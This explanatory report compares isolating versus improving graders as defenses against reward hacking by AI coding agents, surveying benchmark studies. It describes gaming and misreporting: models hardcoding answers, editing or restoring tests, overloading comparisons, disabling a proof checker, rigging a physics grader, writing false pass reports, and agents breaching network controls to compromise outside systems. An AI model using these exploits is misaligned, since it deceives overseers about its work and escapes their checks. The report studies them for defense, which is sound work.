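# Isolating the grader and improving the grader: two defenses against reward hacking

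## What are the two defenses, and which failures are they meant to stop?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI model gets a higher score than its work deserves by exploiting the process that produces the score. Developers use scores to train models and to compare them, so an undeserved score can reinforce the wrong behavior or make a weak model look strong. Developers have two broad defenses. They can keep the model away from the scoring system, or they can make the scoring more accurate. Two versions of a small programming task show why neither defense can replace the other.

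A user asks a model to write a function that sorts a list of numbers. The model works in a folder that holds its code and a test file. The test file runs the function on a few lists and checks that each result is in ascending order. If every check passes, the model gets full marks.

In the first version, the model opens the test file and rewrites the check so that it passes no matter what the function returns. In the second, the model leaves the test file alone and writes a function that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, so the check passes, but the user gets a sorting function that discards their data.

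The empty list is a real example. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark of cheating by coding models, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) trace it to GenProg, an older program that repaired software by simulated evolution. GenProg's verifier checked only whether the output was in order. They think this may be the first recorded case of reward hacking in programming.

The *grader* is whatever turns a model's work into a score. Here it is a test file and the program that runs it, but elsewhere it may be a person or another language model. *Isolation* means stopping the model from reading or changing the grader. A developer could make the test file read-only, or score the function on another machine with a fresh copy of the tests. Either step would defeat the edited test file, but not the empty list, which passes the original check. The empty list exploits a *blind spot*, a kind of work that the grader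 scores too highly even when nobody has interfered with it. *Improvement* addresses blind spots by making the grader's scores match what the user wanted more often. In this case, it would be enough to add one line checking that the output holds the same numbers as the input. That line would not protect against an edited test file, because a model that can edit the file can delete any check in it.

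Current coding tools do both things, though not often when the task is fair. Gabor and colleagues gave three commercial agents (models that run commands and edit files over many steps) a folder with a problem statement, a solution template, some test cases and a testing script, and let them edit every file. On 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hardcoded answers once, meaning it wrote expected outputs into its code instead of computing them. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so three times. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, altered the testing script once. On nine further problems, whose tests rejected some correct answers, Codex hardcoded in four cases, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. Nine problems is a tiny sample, but a higher rate of hardcoding makes sense there, since an honest solution often could not pass.

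The altered script is hard to classify. Gemini's solution was correct and would have passed the original script too, so by a strict definition the agent gained nothing it did not deserve. Gabor and colleagues still count it as reward hacking. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) likewise treats any edit to the test files as a violation, whatever the quality of the final code. The dispute matters little for choosing a defense, because the agent had write access to its own grader and isolation would have removed that access.

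### Gaming and tampering

The usual names for these two failures come from research on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it try actions and scoring the results with a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make higher-reward actions more likely.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, were interested in tasks for which nobody can write down a reward function. They proposed that people judge the agent's behavior, that a neural network learn to predict those judgments, and that its predictions serve as the reward. Such a network is a *reward model*, and it is a grader like any other. Its loopholes come in two kinds:

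- In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards. Their illustration comes from Atari games. When researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it, the reward model's estimate of performance kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.
- In *reward tampering*, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Leike and colleagues list the parts within reach: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observation it receives, the code that implements it, and the place in memory that holds the resulting number. Their example is the game Super Mario World, where a bug lets a player execute arbitrary code from inside the game and so, in theory, write in a higher score.

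The empty list is gaming and the edited test file is tampering. Leike and colleagues also thought the two need different repairs. Gaming is "in principle solvable by improving the reward model", though they add that whether this works in practice is one of the biggest open questions about their proposal. Tampering bypasses or changes the reward model, so a more accurate one may not help. Preventing it might instead require stronger integrity in the software and hardware that run the reward model, and in the feedback that trains it. This report's comparison of isolation and improvement builds on that distinction, which they hedged and did not test.

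They also called the tampering examples of their day somewhat contrived, and said that the size of the problem would depend on how carefully people followed good software design. The point about software design has held up better than the point about contrived examples, though one later experiment was still fairly artificial. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews work by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. The models then rewrote their own reward function in an unfamiliar setting in fewer than one percent of attempts, after a curriculum that may never arise naturally.

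Models hack coding benchmarks without such a curriculum. *Truthgate* (2026) points out that benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which draws its tasks from real software projects, run their tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, which the agent controls. A companion benchmark called ImpossibleBench alters such tasks so that no honest solution can pass. Frontier models often passed anyway, by modifying the tests or special-casing the inputs.

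Terms vary in this literature, but the distinction between corrupting a check and satisfying a bad one recurs. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "specification gaming" for meeting the letter of an objective but missing its intent, and reserves "reward hacking" for exploits of the reward signal or the evaluation mechanism. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists "test-oracle tampering" and "visible-test overfitting" as separate behaviors.

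### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) introduce notation for this distinction in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Let $S$ be the state of the world and $\Theta$ the parameters of the grader, which determine how it converts a state into a number. The *intended reward* is $R(S;\Theta^{\ast})$, where $\Theta^{\ast}$ are the parameters that capture what the user wants. The *observed reward* is $R(S;\Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_t$ are the parameters in force at time $t$. The agent receives only the observed reward.

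In the sorting task, $S$ includes the function the model wrote, and $\Theta_t$ is the test file at the moment of scoring. A model can change $\Theta_t$ by editing the file. It can also leave the file unchanged and return an empty list, which is rewarded because $\Theta_t$ already differed from $\Theta^{\ast}$.

Their running example is a gridworld, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes as a board of cells, much like a chessboard, on which an agent occupies one cell and moves to adjacent ones. This board holds one diamond, two rocks, a goal area and a tile that represents the user. The agent can push rocks and diamonds around, and the user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At each time step the observed reward is

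$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The correct values are $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. The grader starts out with them the wrong way round, so that it rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects both values. But the board also has one tile for each parameter, and when the agent steps on one, that parameter flips between $-1$ and $+1$. Once the objects are in place, three strategies give these rewards per time step:

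| Strategy | $\Theta_{\text{diamond}}$ | $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$ | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, deliver the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Walk around the user, deliver the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Set both parameters to +1, deliver everything | +1 | +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that maximizes observed reward will choose the bottom row. If the developer locks the parameter tiles and does nothing else, the grader is still wrong, and the agent's best remaining strategy is to walk around the user and deliver the rocks. This lowers the observed reward from 3 to 2 and the intended reward from −1 to −2. If the developer instead sets the parameters correctly at the start but leaves the tiles unlocked, the agent flips the rock parameter once and is back in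 the bottom row. Honest delivery is the agent's best strategy only when the parameters are correct and the agent cannot change them.

Everitt and colleagues also count it as tampering when an agent walks around the user and so misses a correction to its grader, because the design assumes that the correction will arrive. Isolation therefore has to protect both the grader and the channel people use to fix it.

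Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a more general test. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) can expect under one reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its total under another. The pair of functions is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

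So the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the first function is observed reward and the second is intended reward, then over a long enough episode, honest delivery and the policy in the bottom row of the table are such a pair. Honest delivery has the lower observed reward (1 versus 3) but the higher intended reward (1 versus −1).

The empty list also meets the condition, even though it involved no tampering. A gap between the two rewards is therefore evidence of hacking, but it doesn't reliably show which defense is needed. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking in coding agents as the pass rate on tests they can see minus the pass rate on held-out tests, and a large gap there could likewise call for either defense. Choosing between them requires knowing how the action affected the score.

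### Three routes from action to score

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to trace how an agent's actions can affect its reward. The agent can influence a part of the grading process only if a chain of arrows leads there from an action. Such a chain makes influence possible, but the diagram alone cannot establish that the agent would gain from it. The paper's diagrams contain three routes from an action $A$ to the reward $R$.

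On the path **through the work** ($A \to S \to R$), the agent changes the world and the grader scores the result. A diamond in the goal area earns its point this way, and so does the empty list that earns full marks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from Boat Race, a gridworld where an agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction and the designers want it to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models of four sizes from the Qwen2.5 family on that reward. The grader worked exactly as written throughout, but all four models learned to step back and forth on a single arrow tile. For the two largest, the observed reward settled at about 22, while the hidden measure of lap-running ended near 0, against a maximum of roughly 50.

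The agent can affect its reward **through the grader's parameters** ($A \to \Theta \to R$) by stepping on a parameter tile or editing the test file. This changes the standard used to grade the work, so the state of the work hardly matters any more.

An agent can raise its reward by corrupting **the information the grader receives** ($A \to \Theta^O \to O \to R$). Most graders receive an observation $O$ rather than the full state of the world, and $\Theta^O$ describes how that observation relates to the facts. In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds board, the grader counts diamonds in a four-tile field of view, and stepping on a certain tile adds a fake diamond to the picture. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent can add four fakes on a board with one real diamond.

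Çağatan and Zhao ran language models in a similar setting, Tomato Watering, where an agent can use a bucket to make every plant appear watered. GPT-5-mini collected an observed reward of 13.26 with a hidden reward of 3.41. They read this as consistent with exploiting the observation channel, and the rewards do show that the model's behavior took that route. But their prompts did not tell the model what the task was, so the rewards are weaker evidence that it was trying to make the plants falsely appear watered.

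A model can also fool a coding test without changing the test file. One trick in ImpossibleBench was to overload the comparison operator by returning an object whose own code makes every comparison come out equal, so the model's code determines the result the test receives. A developer can block this by converting the output to plain text and comparing it in a separate process. No such conversion is possible when a person grades an essay, because the words that could mislead the grader are the work itself.

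Interference with the grader's observations falls partly under each defense. Leike and colleagues classify it as tampering. Everitt and colleagues do too, but they also call it "a specific variety of gaming", because the grader's rule is intact and the error comes from a false input.

The thesis to test is that isolation blocks the route through the grader's parameters and part of the route through its information, while improvement corrects errors on the route through the work. Isolation cannot block the route through the work, because a grader must respond to the work in order to grade it. Isolation does prevent some gaming there when it hides the tests, since a model that cannot read the expected outputs cannot copy them into its code. But hiding the tests only makes the blind spot harder to find, and a model could still arrive at the empty list without seeing them.

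Skalse and colleagues doubt that the distinction between gaming and tampering is so firm. They argue that if the effects of tampering show up in the state of the world, a good enough reward function could penalize it like any other bad behavior, and the two become one problem. In the sorting task, such a grader would give zero to any submission whose test file has changed. This works only while that grader still assigns the score. Everitt and colleagues make this point about reward functions that take the agent's whole history into account. Once the agent has installed a new function, the old one can no longer penalize it. Making the grader more accurate therefore doesn't protect it from being replaced.

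Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defenses. They would rather remove the agent's incentive to tamper. An agent built on their principle of *current-RF optimization* (RF is short for reward function) scores its predicted future with the current reward parameters, $R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ with $k$ fixed at the present step, so changing the parameters later would not raise a plan's score. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report that a standard agent soon learned to tamper in tests on an earlier version of the board, while the redesigned agent did not.

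However, the redesigned agent gathers diamonds as intended if it plans as though no correction were coming, but if it foresees that a corrected grader would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. In either form, the principle leaves open how to specify a good reward function, so an agent with no incentive to tamper can still return an empty list.

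## How does isolating a grader work, and how much cheating does it remove?

Isolating a grader removes the model's access to it but leaves the model's incentives unchanged. One barrier is rarely enough, because the model's work and the grader interact at several points. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) divides a graded run into six stages: setting up the workspace, doing the agent's work, handing off the result, scoring it, collecting the score, and releasing logs and feedback. An agent that cannot reach the grader during one stage may still be able to reach it during the next.

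### From the workspace to the score

Before the model starts, the developer decides what its workspace contains, and the simplest precaution is to leave the tests out. With *hidden tests*, the model in the sorting task gets its instructions but never sees the grader's lists or the expected results. Answers also turn up in places where nobody meant to put them. A task built from a real software project usually comes with the project's history, and that history may include the very fix the model is supposed to write. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how its team deleted later changes from the history of their training tasks, along with other files that could expose the reference solution. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, the scoring rubric enters the agent's container only after the agent's turn has ended. (A container is a walled-off software environment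 with its own files and processes.)

The model then has to run code, and the next group of mechanisms limits what that code can read or change. The model can see *read-only tests*, but it either cannot save changes to them or loses its changes before scoring. Another mechanism runs the model's commands under an unprivileged user account. The answers belong to a different user, so the operating system's ordinary file permissions stop the model from opening or overwriting them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, separates agents from scoring code this way in its Task Standard, a format for packaging tasks. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Agent?* that the agent and the scoring code still share one container there.

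Developers also block network access during this stage so the model cannot look up the answer. The US standards institute NIST reviewed transcripts from 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found two in which OpenAI's o3 had read a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. It found no other model that succeeded this way. Such lookups seem rare, but failures of network controls can be far more serious than a copied fix. In July 2026, as Houlamy and colleagues recount, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past network controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while searching for material about their tasks. They went through a software mirror they were allowed to use, so a list of approved destinations would not have stopped them.

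When the model finishes, its work goes to the grader, and other files or text can go with it. A strict *handoff* passes along only specified files or text. The grader in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reads submissions from a single output folder. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, has a verifier that ignores any finished program in the workspace and rebuilds it from the source files. The software that lists the agent's changes in *sudo L7* does not rely on the workspace's version-control settings, because an agent could use them to hide an edit.

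Scoring is the hardest stage to isolate when the work is a program, because the grader usually has to run the program to test it. A *separate grading environment* protects the tests from whatever the agent did earlier, but the submitted code then runs inside that environment and can interfere there. Houlamy and colleagues note that the standard software for grading SWE-bench uses a fresh container but takes the verdict from a log that the submitted code can write to. The verifier in *Multi-step SWE* reduces this risk by running the agent's code as an unprivileged user that cannot read the expected outputs or write to the reward file. It also gives zero if the program fails to build, fewer tests run than the task declares, or grading exceeds its time limit. Without such rules, grading may be *fail-open*, meaning that it counts a crash, a timeout or a malformed result as a pass.

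SplitBench, a framework by Houlamy and colleagues, goes further by running the submitted code in one environment while a separate program, the oracle, holds the expected answers and decides the score. For the sorting task, the oracle would send a list such as [3, 1, 2] and compare the returned list with [1, 2, 3]. Even code that has taken over the entire test environment can only send back an answer, and that environment never contains the correct one to copy. But if the oracle kept the original check for ascending order, the empty list would still pass.

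If the finished score is stored even briefly in a file that the agent can write to, the agent could change it before anyone uses it, despite all the earlier protections. *sudo L7* describes taking the grade from the grader's own output, after checking that the grader program's digital fingerprint matches that of the released version. Both *sudo L7* and *Multi-step SWE* describe shutting down any processes that the agent left running, because leftover code could otherwise act after the agent's turn ends.

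Once a grader is isolated, an agent can learn about the tests only through the scores it receives. Each score reveals a little, and with enough attempts the agent can fit its work to tests it has never read. *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using separate problems for feedback and for the final test. Its research agents try to improve a small AI system by changing the system's training data, training program and, in some tasks, the software around it. While they work, they can request scores on validation problems from a grader in another container. Each agent then submits one final system, which the grader runs exactly once on hidden test problems without reporting anything back.

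An earlier benchmark, PostTrainBench, had neither separation, and Peng and colleagues cite its finding that some agents trained on the test data. Their own results measure how much the agents improved the systems, not how much cheating the safeguards prevented. In those results, validation scores predicted hidden test scores poorly. GPT-6 Astra had the best validation score on terminal tasks, but its final system solved 13.5% of the hidden test, while Kimi K3's solved 22.4%. Fitting to the validation feedback could explain this, but so could differences between the two sets of terminal tasks, which come from different collections.

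Few benchmarks have all of these protections. BenchJack, an automated audit by a team that includes researchers at UC Berkeley, reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving their tasks.

### Hiding the tests or only locking them

To measure how much cheating a mechanism removes, researchers have to know when a model has cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, so a pass indicates cheating without case-by-case judgment. The benchmark adapts 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems, each calling for a single function, and the multi-file tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 altered their tests to contradict the written instructions.

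Each task has two altered versions. The *one-off* version changes a single expected value, so a test for the sorting task might require [3, 1, 2] to come out as [1, 3, 2]. The *conflicting* version keeps the correct test and adds a copy with a different expected value, so the same input must produce two different outputs. The instructions tell the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they find a test that is wrong. Any pass breaks these instructions, so the pass rate measures how often the models cheat.

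This only works if the altered tasks are impossible. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the project's original fix and an empty submission against each altered test and discarded the task if either passed. That removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, leaving 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions to run, so they could not check its tasks this way.

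In the default setup, the models could read and write the test files and submit up to ten times, with feedback on the tests they failed. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. The rates on LiveCodeBench were much lower, with GPT-5 cheating on 2.9% of the one-off tasks. These models are all more than a year old, but the study is still useful because it compares levels of access on the same tasks.

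These figures are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary work, because the tasks offer no honest way to score. Gabor and colleagues saw only a few cases of cheating on problems that could be solved honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports exploit rates for 13 models on multi-step tasks that offer natural shortcuts. The rates range from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model in the DeepSeek-R1 series.

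Zhong and colleagues next varied how much access models had to the tests in the SWE-bench tasks. When they hid the tests, cheating fell to near zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from models that had written unusually accommodating code in case of unexpected tests, which is not really cheating in the usual sense.

Hiding the tests also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks, probably because tests contain details that the instructions leave out, such as the exact wording of an error message. A model that cannot see the tests may fix the problem sensibly and still fail them. This may be acceptable in a benchmark, since every model faces the same handicap, but it is a real loss for a working programmer. Hiding the tests from a coding assistant would also often be impractical.

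With read-only tests, the models could see the test files, but the researchers reversed any edits before scoring, so editing a test no longer gained the model anything. Performance on the solvable tasks recovered. However, models could still cheat without changing the test file. They could write code that recognizes a test's input and returns the expected value, return objects that compare equal to anything, or keep a counter and answer differently on the second call.

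How much read-only tests help therefore depends on how a model tends to cheat. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated by modifying the tests in more than 79% of cases, so read-only tests were particularly effective against Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, each of which made up more than 14% of their cases. On the one-off tasks, the OpenAI models mostly special-cased, which read-only tests do not prevent. A model could switch to another method when it cannot edit the tests. Zhong and colleagues ran the models again under each condition, so their comparison includes any such switching within a run, but not what a model might learn from being trained against read-only tests.

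Restricting feedback had a smaller effect. Averaged over the models, allowing multiple submissions instead of one raised the cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the solvable versions from 80% to 83%. Allowing only one submission therefore reduces cheating modestly but also loses some honest passes.

For some models, the option to end a task by flagging it for a human reduced cheating nearly as much as hiding the tests. When Zhong and colleagues offered this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small drop in honest performance. Opus 4.1 changed much less. The model can still cheat, so this isn't isolation, but the result suggests that much of the cheating happened because models had no approved way to give up.

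### A record that the agent cannot edit

*Truthgate* lets the agent see tests while it works, as programmers normally do, but isolates the evidence of what the agent did. Each run takes place in a container without network access. A program outside the container records each tool call and signs the record with a cryptographic key, so any later change to the record invalidates the signature. The operating system counts network traffic separately. After the container stops, the host machine copies the workspace and runs the task's original, correct tests on the copy. The agent never sees those tests, and no part of the verdict depends on the agent's own account of its work.

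The experiments tested newer models on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. Every pass relied on a special case in the solution. No model passed a conflicting task, as expected, since a single special case cannot satisfy two contradictory tests. The agents could edit the visible tests, but no passing submission contained an edited test. Read-only tests would therefore have prevented few if any of these cheats, although they had worked well against Opus 4.1 a year earlier. That earlier result came from SWE-bench tasks, so the models' habits may have changed, or models may cheat differently on LiveCodeBench's simpler problems.

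Hidden tests would have prevented more cheating than withholding feedback. *Truthgate* analyzes 55 cheats from these runs and a follow-up. In 16 of them, the model read the test file, saw the contradiction and wrote a special case to match the tests into its first version of the code. It had not yet run any test, so withholding feedback would not have stopped it.

The signed record was a weak detector of cheating by itself. Fixed rules that looked for signs such as edited tests, copied test values and network attempts caught 27 of the 55 cheating runs. They missed special cases that did not repeat a value from the test, such as a general rule changed just enough to fit it. A language model that read the record caught all 55, but it also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Three of those five involved a supposedly fair task whose tests contradicted its instructions, so those flags had some basis.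 Gabor and colleagues found something similar on their own benchmark, where a language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and held-out tests added very little.

We should not expect a perfect score on short functions to carry over to larger projects. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for cheating in transcripts, the monitors caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks, where cheating models sometimes gave a plausible engineering reason for what they had done. The judge in *Truthgate* was Sonnet 5.5, which also produced most of the cheats.

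The record of the agent's actions preserved events that left no trace in the finished work. In three runs, Sonnet rewrote the visible test so that it would pass, ran it, and restored the original in its next action, so the final files looked untouched. In a separate trial of 40 runs, where the agent could also edit its own transcript, it began five runs by writing a report that claimed the tests had passed, although no test had run yet. The agent corrected all five reports before finishing, so the false claims appear only in the record of its actions.

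No agent tampered with the transcript in any of those 40 runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. A developer might want protection anyway, because a scripted demonstration showed that tampering can work. An agent sent out a planted password, then rewrote its transcript to remove the evidence. A simple keyword detector that read the transcript found nothing wrong, but the signed record still held the deleted actions. The demonstration doesn't measure how often a model would try this attack.

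The largest effect in *Truthgate* came from adding a sentence to the prompt. On the same 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times with the standard prompt. Telling Sonnet that an AI would review the session reduced the count to 8. Telling it that a person would, or adding the words "This session is recorded," reduced the count to 6, and telling it not to special-case tests reduced it to 1. Honest performance hardly changed, with 28 or 29 passes out of 30 in every condition.

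To test whether such notices just push cheating out of sight, the experimenter gave Sonnet an extra tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 under the recording notice alone, and did not use the supposedly private tool to write any of the four cheats. The plain instruction worked best even though it mentioned no observer, so the prospect of getting caught explains at most part of the effect. These results come from a single-author preprint that used one company's models on short problems and tested the notices only on Sonnet. Still, a developer can easily add such a sentence, so the practical question is how well isolation prevents cheating when a model ignores the instruction.

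### Six mechanisms against recorded exploits

The experiments so far each vary one or two protections. Zheng and colleagues compare six of them on the same collection of exploits. They first list seven conditions that a trustworthy score has to meet, which they call integrity dimensions:

| Dimension | Condition |
|---|---|
| I1, observation | The agent does not see protected material, such as hidden answers |
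| I2, authority | The agent does not control anything that belongs to the grader |
| I3, handoff | Only declared files or text pass from the agent to the grader |
| I4, reward provenance | The reported score comes from the trusted grader |
| I5, failure handling | Crashes, timeouts, malformed results and skipped tests do not count as passes |
| I6, release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftovers from earlier runs do not leak protected information or affect later runs |
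| I7, semantic adequacy | Passing the check means what the benchmark's designers intended |

In the sorting task, an edited test file breaks I2. The empty list breaks only I7, because the agent saw nothing secret, changed nothing of the grader's and submitted exactly the file it was supposed to.

The exploits come from a pool of more than 31,000 public agent runs on three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench and ClawsBench. Zheng and colleagues selected 456 runs with complete records, and three annotators reviewed each one. They found reward hacking in 314 of them, or 69%, and divided it into 419 separate episodes across 178 task packages. (A package contains everything that defines a task, including its tests.)

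The corpus is better suited to showing how agents cheat than how often. The 69% figure is not the rate of cheating on these benchmarks, because the runs were not a random sample and some came from efforts to provoke cheating. The 314 runs would be about 1% of the whole pool, but that isn't a cheating rate either, because nobody labeled the rest.

For every episode, Zheng and colleagues determined whether a given mechanism, used alone, would have blocked the agent's route. They applied a fairly strict standard, crediting a mechanism for a package on a given dimension only if it blocked every recorded episode of that kind in the package.

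| Mechanism, used alone | Share of exposed packages it would have cleared |
|---|---|
| Separate grading environment | 82–95% on each of I1 to I4 |
| Hiding the grader's files until scoring | Most of what a separate environment clears on I1 |
| Unprivileged user account | About half on I1 and on I2 |
| Read-only task files | A third on I2 |
| Tighter limits on system calls and privileges | 2% |
| Blocked network | 2% |

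The separate environment does best because it acts on several stages. It puts the grader's files out of the agent's reach, doesn't carry over most of the agent's changes, and computes the score elsewhere. It was also the only mechanism that cleared any packages on I3, I4 or I6. Hiding the grader's files gave most of the benefit on I1, which means that most leaks in this corpus involved files in the agent's environment. A developer with little time should probably start by hiding those files.

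Making files read-only helped less than one might expect. A grader depends on more than its test files, and an agent that cannot edit the tests may still be able to alter the software that runs them. Likewise, the lock on the test file in the sorting task protects the checks but not the programming language's own tools, which the checks rely on.

The low figure for network blocking fits with what NIST found on SWE-bench Verified, where lookups were rare. Nearly all of the recorded exploits used something already on the machine. But the table counts packages without weighing the harm involved, so an agent that breaks into another company's systems would add only one to the count. The 2% figure is therefore a poor reason to leave the network open, particularly in evaluations of hacking ability.

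No mechanism cleared any package on I5 or I7, because both depend on how the grader interprets a result, not on who can reach it.

Zheng and colleagues also checked the mechanisms in a simplified mathematical model of the six stages. A program searched the model for any sequence of events that would break one of the first six conditions. In the model, a separate environment fully blocks I1, I3 and I4, but for the recorded exploits the figure is below 100%. Most of the difference comes from channels that the model treats as harmless. For example, answers might be available on the public web or in a mailbox that the agent has to read for the task. The model also treats a submitted file as a single object, so it cannot represent something harmful inside it.

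The larger problem is that none of these percentages comes from a new run. The table gives the share of packages whose known exploits a mechanism would have blocked, and those were usually the easiest exploits available. An agent facing a separate environment might have looked for another exploit, given up, or solved the task honestly. If some of the blocked agents had found another way to cheat, the real reduction in cheating would be smaller.

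### Attackers who know the defense

Isolation looks less effective in experiments with adaptive attackers. Houlamy and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues, who moved the grader for a set of Terminal-Bench tasks into a separate container, started it from a clean copy, and strengthened it over several rounds of attack. The strongest attacker that could read the grading code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

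This is compatible with the 82–95% in the table. Zheng and colleagues counted packages whose recorded exploits would have failed, while Zeng and colleagues counted successes by an attacker that set out to beat the grader and could study it first. Few agents in ordinary use behave like that attacker, but the 63% shows how much of the apparent protection can depend on the agent not trying anything new. The 63% matters more to a developer who trains a model against the same grader for thousands of attempts, since training will reinforce any exploit that works.

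Houlamy and colleagues think the weak point in that experiment was that the agent's code still ran where the grader computed the verdict. SplitBench separates the two by moving the expected answers and the verdict to the oracle. They tested it on two existing benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, using coding agents to convert the tasks while keeping the original instructions and checks.

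Conversion cost a median of about $10 per task and worked for 180 of 202 tasks. On those 180, SplitBench and the original graders agreed on 98.7% of agents' attempts, so the extra isolation rarely changed the verdict on ordinary work. The conversion agents also devised 429 attacks to test the new graders. The original graders accepted 230 of these, and SplitBench accepted none. This comparison somewhat favors SplitBench, because each conversion had to reject these attacks.

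The harder test used new attackers that could read all of a task's grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts, and Houlamy and colleagues found no successful attack that exploited a flaw in the framework. Most of the successful attacks exploited weak tests in the original tasks, which the conversion had preserved.

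## What still gets past a grader that the model cannot touch?

Isolating the grader leaves problems besides weak tests, even when the grader is an ordinary program and nobody has to judge the work by reading it. A submission can contain something that changes what the grader's check means, the model may find the answer outside the protected area, or the grader may count an error as a pass. Tighter isolation would stop only some of these failures.

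### Submissions that change the check

Zheng and colleagues describe a theorem-proving task in which the agent had to write a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small trusted program called the kernel normally checks that every Lean proof is valid. The grader was isolated from the agent and rebuilt the project from scratch with the agent's changes to the proof source. But those changes included an invalid proof and a setting that switched off the kernel's check. The grader followed its procedure and gave full marks to a proof the kernel would have rejected.

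The agent had also tried to edit the project's saved build files, but it abandoned the attempt and the edit never reached the grader. The successful exploit was in the proof source, which the agent was supposed to submit. In the sorting task, the equivalent would be a solution file that replaces the grader's checking function as soon as the grader loads the file.

Some submissions interfere with grading only when the grader runs them. In another task, the agent had to write a program that plans how a two-legged robot walks, jumps and runs. The program contained a function that rewrote the grader's description of the robot, making its parts almost weightless and removing the damping from its joints, so that almost any movement would satisfy the physics check. The agent had revised the program to make sure the function could find this description during grading. During its turn, the agent wrote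 only the permitted file and a scratch file, so a record of its actions showed no tampering.

This problem is older than language models. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) review 33 studies of how researchers check software fixes. They describe an audit of early repair programs in which one setup for testing fixes to the programming language PHP let the modified version of PHP help judge its own tests.

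Tighter isolation would stop many of these exploits. The robot grader could keep its description of the robot where submitted code cannot change it, and PHP's tests could run under an unmodified copy of PHP. The proof is harder to isolate because the setting arrived inside a file that the grader had to accept. Zheng and colleagues argue that banning that one setting would not fix the underlying problem, and that the grader needs a general rule about what a submission may control.

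A stricter criterion can help enforce such a rule. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of software fixes with machine-checked proofs, accepts a proof only if it imports code from an approved list and uses no command that lets it skip a step. A rule for handling crashes would have made no difference in the theorem-proving case, since nothing crashed.

### Answers from outside the boundary

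In Zheng and colleagues' other main example, an agent received a telecom company's messy billing records and had to group them by customer, a task known as entity resolution. The agent found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded the files with the correct groupings, and converted them into the required format. Its submission passed all ten tests. In another run, an agent worked out the groupings from the records and earned the same reward.

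A test that looks only at the submitted file cannot reliably tell an honest answer from a copied one, because the two can be identical. Telling them apart requires a record of where the answer came from and a decision about which sources were allowed. Going online was not itself a violation, because the task allowed network access.

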